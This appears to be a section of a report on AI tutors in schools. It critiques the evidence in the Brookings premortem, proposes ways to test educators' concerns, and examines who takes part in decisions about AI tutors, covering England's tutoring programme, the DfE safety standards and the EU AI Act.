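Of the responses that Brookings collected, 56% were about harms and 44% were about benefits. These percentages cannot show that the harms are greater than the benefits. The project's first question was what negative risks AI poses to students. The second, as worded in the Chinese summary, was how to prevent those risks while making the most of AI's potential, which presupposes that the risks exist. A study that starts from risks will collect many responses about them. Each response also counts the same, whether it concerns one copied homework answer or a child who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

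The answers depended heavily on who gave them. Brookings charted the risks named by 298 of the participants: 117 teachers, 72 experts, 68 students and 41 parents. The table shows the percentages that fitzyhistory reports from that chart.

| Kind of risk | Students | Parents | Teachers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive development | 65% | 46% | 44% | 18% |
| Safety | Not reported | 3% | 6% | 27% |

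The students' 65% shows only that the harm is on many students' minds, though fitzyhistory takes it to mean that the problem is bigger than adults realise. Safety would have ranked above cognitive development if Brookings had asked only experts, and below it if Brookings had asked only teachers, although both groups were talking about the same technology.

The 6% figure for teachers is compatible with the Wisconsin survey, where safety was one of teachers' two highest priorities. The Wisconsin researchers asked every teacher about safety and defined it as physical and psychological well-being. One teacher explained that students do not learn when they feel unsafe or are too stressed. Brookings' category includes data breaches, surveillance and sexualised content, which a teacher may consider very important without raising them unprompted.

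Brookings bases its conclusion more on an argument than on the counts. It argues that the risks differ in kind from the benefits, because they undermine children's basic development and so may prevent the benefits from happening. In the Chinese summary's example, even good AI materials will not achieve much if students and teachers stop trusting each other. This argument would be just as strong if 56% of the responses had been about benefits.

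A harm that blocks several benefits deserves early attention, even if few people mention it. But this does not establish that the harms outweigh the benefits overall. For example, a tutor might reduce trust very slightly and improve reading a great deal. Comparing the two would require knowing how many children are affected and how much each gains or loses.

That information would have to come from the studies that Brookings reviewed, but the researchers acknowledge that there is little rigorous long-term evidence about AI's effects on learning and well-being, according to Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI’s risks in education* (2026). GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) similarly notes that the researchers' method, a premortem, has to do without long-term data or hindsight.

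William Penuel, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center. According to the centre's summary, *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), he praised the report's breadth and found it useful for anticipating harms and benefits. His main criticism of its evidence was that the report does not systematically weigh studies and other sources by quality or type, so readers can draw different conclusions from them. This is a serious problem for a claim that one side outweighs the other, because a randomised trial and a teacher's impression should not count equally, even if both can be worth including.

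The conclusion also covers much more than AI tutors, because Brookings studied generative AI in general, including companion apps and children's unsupervised use at home. In its slides, Brookings associates the benefits with "narrow" uses of AI and the risks with "wide" ones. A tutor that a school uses for one subject is closer to the narrow kind, so it could do more good than harm even if Brookings is right about AI as a whole. Trials of tutors have found both gains and losses, so whether such a tutor does more good than harm is still unsettled.

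The best defence of the premortem is that long-term evidence about a harm to children arrives only after many children have experienced it. Mishra (2026), a member of the project's task force, writes in *An AI Premortem* that when social media was new, he and other educators concentrated on how to use it in class and paid much less attention to what it might do to society. Brookings' *AI's future for students is in our hands* also presents the report as the start of a conversation.

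Both sides have a point, because they are judging the report by different standards. The premortem gives good reasons to look for damage to thinking, relationships and trust before it becomes hard to reverse. But its statement that the risks currently overshadow the benefits is the judgement of well-informed people, not a measurement.

### Pairing a concern with a measurement

Fortune (2026) quotes a teacher from the Brookings study who said, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems." This remark is more useful as a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong than as an addition to the count of people who raised the same concern. For an AI tutor, the hypothesis might be that students who use it for a year will solve fewer unfamiliar problems on their own than similar students who do not.

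The table pairs this and other concerns with measurements that could support or weaken them.

| Concern | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Students become worse at solving problems | Randomly assign classes to use the tutor or not, then test everyone without it at the end of the year and again months later | Students who had the tutor do at least as well |
| Students think they are learning when they are not | Have students with and without the tutor predict their exam marks | Students with the tutor do not overestimate their marks more than the others |
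| The tutor treats some students unfairly | Submit the same work with different descriptions of the student | Teachers who cannot see the descriptions find the feedback equally good |
| The company keeps messages it promised to delete | Have an independent auditor inspect its systems and backups after the deletion date | The auditor finds no messages |
| Students stop asking teachers for help | Count students' questions to teachers in classes with and without the tutor | The numbers are similar |

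The Brookings slides illustrate the test for unfairness with two requests for feedback on an essay, one for a seventh-grader who listens to rap and the other for one who listens to classical music. The student's taste in music should not affect the feedback. One pair of replies could differ by chance, so a tester would need many essays and several replies to each request.

The person who raised the concern should help choose the measurement. A teacher who says that students "can't reason" may mean that they give up quickly, or that they can't explain an answer they got right. An ordinary mathematics exam could miss both problems. If the researchers choose the exam without asking the teacher what they meant, good scores may refute a claim the teacher never made.

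A finding of no difference also needs careful interpretation. In Google's 2025 trial, supervised LearnLM probably prepared students better for the next topic than human tutors alone did, but the trial could not rule out that it prepared them slightly worse. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how large a harm would matter and make the study big enough to detect it. Otherwise a developer could run a small trial, find no difference, and claim that teachers' concerns were unfounded.

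Schools often have to choose a tutor before such results exist. They can still weigh a concern by how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to undo. For example, a school worried about lost skills could give a short test without AI every term and compare the results with those of earlier years. This would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because other things change from year to year, but it could reveal a large drop early enough to respond.

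Some disagreements would remain even with perfect measurements. If a test showed that a tutor produces racist content in one conversation out of a million, the teacher who refused to gamble might still refuse, without being mistaken about the probability. Measurement is needed to establish how often a harm happens, since a participant's guess may be far off, but the people who would have to live with the harm should have a say in how much it matters.

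## Who takes part and whether it changes decisions

Most of the people who will be affected by the harms of AI tutors never take part in research about them. When people do take part, it is often hard to tell whether anyone with the power to change a tutor acted on what they said.

### Who is missing

Research on what students think of AI tutors relies mainly on teenagers and university students in wealthy countries, most of whom already use AI. The table lists four groups that researchers seldom reach, with invented examples of risks each group might notice first.

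| Group | Who took part instead | Risk that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Young children | Mostly students aged 12 or older, and teachers who spoke about younger ones | A six-year-old believes that the tutor is a person |
| People who avoid AI | 22 of Harvey and colleagues' 23 educators had used a language model | Students who refuse to use the tutor fall behind |
| People in poorer countries | 27 of Harvey and colleagues' 29 participants were in the United States | Lessons stop when a family runs out of mobile data |
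| Disabled pupils | None of the main findings about students' worries comes specifically from disabled pupils | The tutor treats slow typing as a lack of effort |

Younger children can help identify the risks of AI tutors. The report on the Department for Education's 2025 dialogues covers pupils from Year 6, aged 10 and 11, up to Year 13. Some of the youngest suggested that AI tools might be smarter than their teachers, or said that "AI can't get mad at you". A child who believes both has a reason to trust the tutor when its answer differs from the teacher's.

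Choosing participants at random would not fill these gaps. If one pupil in 50 uses a screen reader, a random group of 17, the number of teenagers in two of the American workshops, would include none 71% of the time. Researchers have to look for these pupils deliberately, for example through disability organisations.

EdTech Hub's *What teachers are telling us about AI in education* reports on a survey meant to reach more countries. Teacher organisations shared it through their networks, and more than 800 teachers in 29 countries, 15 of them low- or middle-income, responded. Most respondents were already interested in AI, with 82% using it in their teaching or school and half trying new AI tools as soon as they heard about them. EdTech Hub deliberately accepted this skew because early adopters can give early signs of how a technology will spread.

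Early adopters may run into problems before their colleagues do, but they can't explain why a colleague stays away from AI. EdTech Hub has therefore also been running focus groups with teachers who do not use AI or have less access to technology. Of the teachers who named a fear in its research, 55% feared damage to students' thinking. That percentage excludes respondents who did not name a fear.

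Four in five respondents were interested in joining a group that gives feedback on AI tools or helps design them. EdTech Hub planned four months of similar work with organisations in Pakistan, Rwanda and Tanzania, and wants teachers to influence both whether and how schools use AI. But all three organisations were already exploring AI, so a teacher there may find it easier to ask for a better AI tool than to ask for no AI tool at all.

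### Consent and speaking freely

Before a child can take part in research at school, researchers normally need a parent's permission, the child's own agreement and the school's approval. Each requirement excludes some children. A child is left out if a parent can't read the form, distrusts the school or forgets to sign, and a head teacher whose school is having trouble with an AI tutor may not want outsiders to hear about it.

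A child's agreement to join a study may not mean much when the whole class is taking part and the teacher has set aside a lesson for it. Pupils can refuse more easily if they have another activity to do and can skip questions without giving a reason.

Participants also have to understand the question. The organisers of the Department for Education's dialogues saw pupils take "personal data" to mean details such as a name and address, rather than their past work and marks. A pupil who thinks this could agree to share data with a researcher, or approve of a tutor's use of data, without realising that the data include their mistakes.

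A teacher in the room can change what pupils are willing to admit. Seki and colleagues' adult participants gradually revealed more about breaking course rules when no faculty were there. A 13-year-old may also hesitate to criticise an AI tutor their teacher chose. Connected by Data's (2025) workshop slides for the dialogues mention "your teacher or group leader", so many pupils probably spoke in front of staff. This is unlikely to explain their near-unanimous support for official checks on AI tools, but it may have affected what they said about their own use of AI.

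Researchers can ask the teacher to leave, collect unsigned answers or let older pupils lead the discussion. They can't promise complete secrecy, because they have to pass it on if a child reveals abuse, and they should tell pupils this at the start.

### How much power participants have

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. The ladder's eight rungs rank forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. The examples in the table are invented.

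| Level | Rungs, from the bottom up | Example with an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | A company invites teachers to a "feedback day" that is really a sales event |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | A company interviews students, or gives one of them a seat on a panel that it can overrule |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A school can't switch the tutor on until teachers and students agree |

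Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism because nothing guarantees that anyone will act on the views people give. By that standard, most research with teachers and learners on AI tutors is tokenism. Such research can still identify risks, but removing them takes more power. For example, the guidance counsellor worried that no adult would hear about abuse. Preventing that would require decisions about software, privacy and staff that a counsellor doesn't control.

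In 2007 Laura Lundy, a scholar of children's rights, published a model of children's participation based on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The article gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them and requires adults to give those views due weight. Lundy argued that, besides the chance to speak, children need a safe space in which to form a view, help to express it, an audience with responsibility for the decision, and influence over the result. Influence means that adults must take the children's views seriously, though they need not do whatever the children ask. In later work, Lundy stressed that adults must also tell the children what they decided and why.

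Critics argue that participation in AI seldom gives people power over decisions. A 2023 review by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, cited by Seki and colleagues, concluded that many projects consult people without giving them power. Mona Sloane and colleagues argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that people already contribute to AI as unpaid workers, for example when they label pictures to prove that they are human, and that companies can call this participation to make it sound democratic. A student who corrects an AI tutor's mistakes may be doing the same kind of work, as one of the teenagers in the 2021 workshop feared. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn in *Power to the People?* (2022) that companies can take a community's knowledge and approval while keeping all the control.

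Developers can reply that sharing power is slow and expensive, that a process suited to one classroom won't work for a product with millions of users, and that teachers and students lack the necessary expertise. Seki and colleagues partly agree, noting that participatory design takes time and money, may not transfer easily between institutions, and can burden people with tasks they have no training for.

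Cost is a weak objection when the aim is to identify risks. Harvey and colleagues paid their 23 educators a total of $1,150, and although the researchers' own time must have cost far more, a company with 10,000 active users can probably afford a similar study. Scale is a stronger objection, since a panel of 20 people can't represent students in 50 countries, but neither can a company's own safety team. Whether expertise matters depends on the question. A 14-year-old can't check how a company encrypts messages but may know better than the company whether classmates would mind a teacher reading their messages.

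### What happens to the risks people report

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies from 2019 to 2026 to see what researchers have done about the risks that AI poses to people under 18. For each countermeasure, they recorded whether researchers had only proposed it, built a working design or evaluated it. For most risks, researchers had only proposed countermeasures. They had built few and evaluated even fewer.

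The evaluations often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm. For example, a test might show that a filter detects most messages about self-harm, but students' safety also depends on who receives the alert and what that person does next.

Some of the countermeasures that Saha and colleagues list would give teachers more power. These include a role in procurement, ways to contest an algorithm's judgement, and checks that the finished product still meets people's requirements. A role in procurement would address one complaint educators made to Harvey and colleagues, that districts choose tools without asking them.

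Participation may change decisions more often than it appears to in these studies. Saha and colleagues searched only computing and security publications, and 71 of the 100 studies came from one conference. Researchers can publish an idea there without following it up, and a company that fixes a problem may never write about it. One author also did most of the classification, and the studies cover much more than tutoring, including AI in child welfare. Even so, someone who described a risk in one of these studies usually had no published evidence that doing so had led to any change.

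Saha and colleagues also describe a review by Oguine and colleagues, which found that research on generative AI often defines young people's safety by adults' views and technical signals instead of young people's own experience. These definitions can conflict. An adult may think a student is safer when someone monitors the chat, while some of the German students felt pressure because every attempt counted.

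### England's AI tutoring programme

The UK government is trying to involve teachers in a national AI tutoring programme. According to its January 2026 press release, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, teachers will help create the tools, and schools will have them by the end of 2027.

*Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) lists the eight suppliers the government chose in June: Google, Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything Education, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. They share £2.88 million equally, or £360,000 each, although the government had advertised £300,000 each. The difference is exactly 20%, the rate of value-added tax, so the two figures may be the same payment with and without the tax.

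**Teachers** work with the suppliers on the design and help to write a national benchmark. According to the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, hundreds of teachers are creating example classroom interactions and rules for scoring them. This may be their best chance to add a harm to the official list. If a teacher writes an example in which a tutor keeps asking questions after the pupil has understood, the government can test every new model for that fault. However, according to the government page *AI Classroom Tutors*, a taskforce of specialists is in charge of delivering the benchmark, and they may make the final decision on what it covers.

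**Pupils** will use the tools, and some may join the design work at their schools, but neither the tender nor the press releases describe a comparable role for them or a stage at which they identify risks.

The choice of schools also limits what the programme can find. *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the tender from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, required each supplier to apply with three or four state schools. In at least three of them, the share of pupils eligible for free school meals had to be above the national average of 25.7%, which keeps disadvantaged pupils in the programme. But the schools also needed adequate inspection results and no unresolved safeguarding problems with the government. This could exclude struggling schools, where staff may have the least time to deal with a tutor's mistakes. From September 2026, suppliers could also work with schools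 that have less technology or serve poorer areas, but only "as needed".

The Tutors' Association, which represents more than 1,500 tutors, complained that the government had not consulted the people who already teach one to one. Its vice-president, Carl Morris, told Kenney that creating a product with teachers is not the same as having an educator involved when a child uses it. The objection is serious because the department's most senior official, Susan Acland-Hood, expects the tools to help mainly outside the classroom, for example with homework. Teachers supervise the school trials, so a trial can go well partly because of a teacher who won't be there when a pupil uses the tool at home.

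### Did pupils change the standards?

All the tutoring tools must meet the safety standards that the Department for Education (DfE) updated in January 2026. The dialogues with pupils satisfy much of Lundy's model. Pupils had space to give their views in more than 50 workshops at 23 schools and other settings. They had help expressing themselves, including balanced materials and creative exercises, and the department was their audience. The table compares what they said with the standards in DfE's *Generative AI* (2026) to look for signs that pupils influenced them.

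| What pupils said | What the standards contain |
|---|---|
| AI should encourage step-by-step learning instead of giving direct answers | Products should start with hints and give a full solution only after a genuine attempt |
| AI tutors should never discuss personal issues such as family problems | Products should avoid such conversations but alert the school to possible safeguarding issues |
| AI tools should not pretend to have feelings | Products should avoid names, characters and phrases that suggest a person |
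| Someone should officially check tools before schools use them | Suppliers should assess the risks and test their own products |
| Students should help to decide whether tools are ready | Suppliers should test products with children |

Pupils got much of what they wanted from the tools, but less from the process. The DfE expects suppliers to consult educators, child safety experts, ethicists and psychologists regularly, but pupils are not on that list. It also expects suppliers to publish records of expert oversight, but does not expect them to publish what teachers and pupils told them. Davies, who organised the dialogues, has asked the department to give students a stronger role in deciding whether tools are ready.

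The timing also makes it unlikely that pupils were the only source of the changes. The dialogues ended on 15 December 2025, and the Department for Education published the standards five weeks later, with Christmas in between. Pupils may have confirmed a draft or changed some of its wording. In slides from March 2026, the department placed pupils' views just before the matching standards, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

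In her speech announcing the update, the Education Secretary credited work with firms such as Google and Microsoft on the original framework, according to the Department for Education. Google is now one of the eight suppliers.

Under the standards, products should report to teachers how long each learner uses them, how often learners ask the AI to do their thinking, and how personal or emotional each learner's messages are, though not the messages themselves. This could help a teacher notice a pupil in trouble, but it could also make pupils feel watched, a harm that students elsewhere have identified. Most participants in the dialogues also opposed giving educational AI unrestricted use of data. The department therefore has a good reason to ask pupils specifically about this rule.

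### Who can stop the programme

DSIT published the contract details on 3 July 2026. At the time, the government's page listed the programme as in the "discovery" phase, with co-design and pilots to follow over the coming year.

Acland-Hood told a parliamentary committee about the tools, "If it does not work, we will not do it." The government can therefore stop, but stopping would be more embarrassing because it announced the number of pupils and the launch date before the trials began. It also supported the plan with a figure of five months' extra progress, but Chantler-Hicks (2026) points out in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that this figure comes from studies of tuition by adults, not by AI. Becky Francis, who heads the foundation behind the figure, described the evidence on AI tutoring as "in its infancy".

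Teachers and pupils have no power of their own to halt the programme. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises a broader version of this criticism by the researcher Ben Williamson, who argues that a plan to build prototypes, test them and then scale up a standard tutor conflicts with treating AI in schools as a public controversy that needs democratic debate. A notable minority of pupils in the dialogues wanted a ban or very limited use, but co-designing a tutor gives them no opportunity to argue for either.

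The pupils' wish for official checks has made more progress. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*, the government at first offered only to "consider consulting" on a certification scheme for generative AI in education. In November 2026, it opened a consultation on a scheme for educational technology that the DfE would run. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that certification would focus on safety requirements and could become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. In its *Call for Submissions*, the Oxford University group AIEOU has asked for illustrated examples of safe and unsafe products to help children, parents and teachers respond.

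### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act encourages but does not require organisations to consult the people affected by educational AI. The Act treats several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including evaluating learning outcomes, whether or not the results are used to steer a student's learning. Many AI tutors could fit this description, although one that only answers questions might not.

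Before using a high-risk system, a state school must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's introductory recitals say that schools "could" involve representatives of affected groups in this assessment, but the binding articles do not require this. Developers of high-risk systems must consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18, but do not have to consult anyone in that age group. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, so some teachers would have a right to know about a tool but no right to influence whether it is chosen.

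These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. A delay would change when schools must carry out the assessment but not whom they must consult.

European data protection law goes a little further by requiring organisations that must assess a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". A tutoring company can argue that consultation is not appropriate, but it needs a reason.

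### Students who wrote the policy

The students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County had much more control over their project than the pupils in England. The two students who led the three workshops are the paper's joint first authors. All the participants had recently taken the design course they discussed, and faculty could not see the raw transcripts. The group brainstormed, drafted, tried out and revised policies.

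Several of their ten recommendations address the risks to students when rules are vague or unequal. They recommend that instructors give concrete examples of acceptable and unacceptable AI use for each assignment, and that everyone have access to the same tools. They considered complete chat logs tedious for both students and graders, so they suggest that students explain their AI use in two or three sentences instead. They also say English learners should be able to use AI to refine their writing, and should ask it to explain the changes.

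Students can write bad rules too. One student recommendation limits AI to 50% of the work on an assignment, but nobody can reliably measure what share of an essay's ideas came from a chatbot. An instructor who tried to enforce the limit could make the false accusations that students fear.

The students published the recommendations in a booklet that circulated on campus, and the university library keeps a copy. They controlled the discussion and the text but not the courses. The university leaves instructors to say whether a class allows AI freely, with restrictions or not at all, so an instructor can ignore all ten recommendations. The participants did start to use AI more deliberately.

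The dialogues in England were nearly the reverse. More than 1,000 pupils took part, and a government department was waiting for the results. But the discussion started from ten statements that the organisers had developed with the department, although pupils could add their own. An organisation that wanted to give students control and also reach many of them could let a small group set the questions, put these to many more students, and agree in advance that someone with authority will respond.

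### Signs of real influence

An answer is most useful when the organisation publishes its decision and reason for each concern. A company might write, "Pupils asked us to delete chats every night. We will keep them for 30 days so that schools can investigate reports of abuse." The pupils could then dispute the reason. Rejected concerns are especially informative, because a company that lists only the suggestions it accepted may have been planning those changes anyway. Google's report on LearnLM-Tutor contains too little of this information to show which risks came from participants. Connected by Data promised to send the pupils' teachers or group leaders an update after the dialogues, and a list of decisions with reasons would have been worth including.

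Participants can influence a decision, not just comment on it, if they have the power to delay a launch. Nearly all the pupils in England said official checks should come first, even if schools have to wait longer for the latest models. A school or government could let a panel of teachers and students postpone a tutor until it passes a particular test, such as alerting the right adult when a pupil mentions abuse. The main objection is that a few unrepresentative people could block a tool that would help thousands. A time limit reduces that danger. For example, the panel could delay the launch by one term, after which the government would have to fix the problem or explain publicly why it was going ahead.

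Some harms appear only after months of use, so researchers also need to return once a tutor is in schools. They can ask the original participants whether the changes solved the problem. CoBi's designers had not yet checked their redesign with students in classrooms. Suppliers in England will report on their tools' effects at the end of the pilot, but a supplier benefits from reporting good results and hears most from people who still use its product. Someone else should run the follow-up interviews, starting with pupils who have stopped using the tutor.
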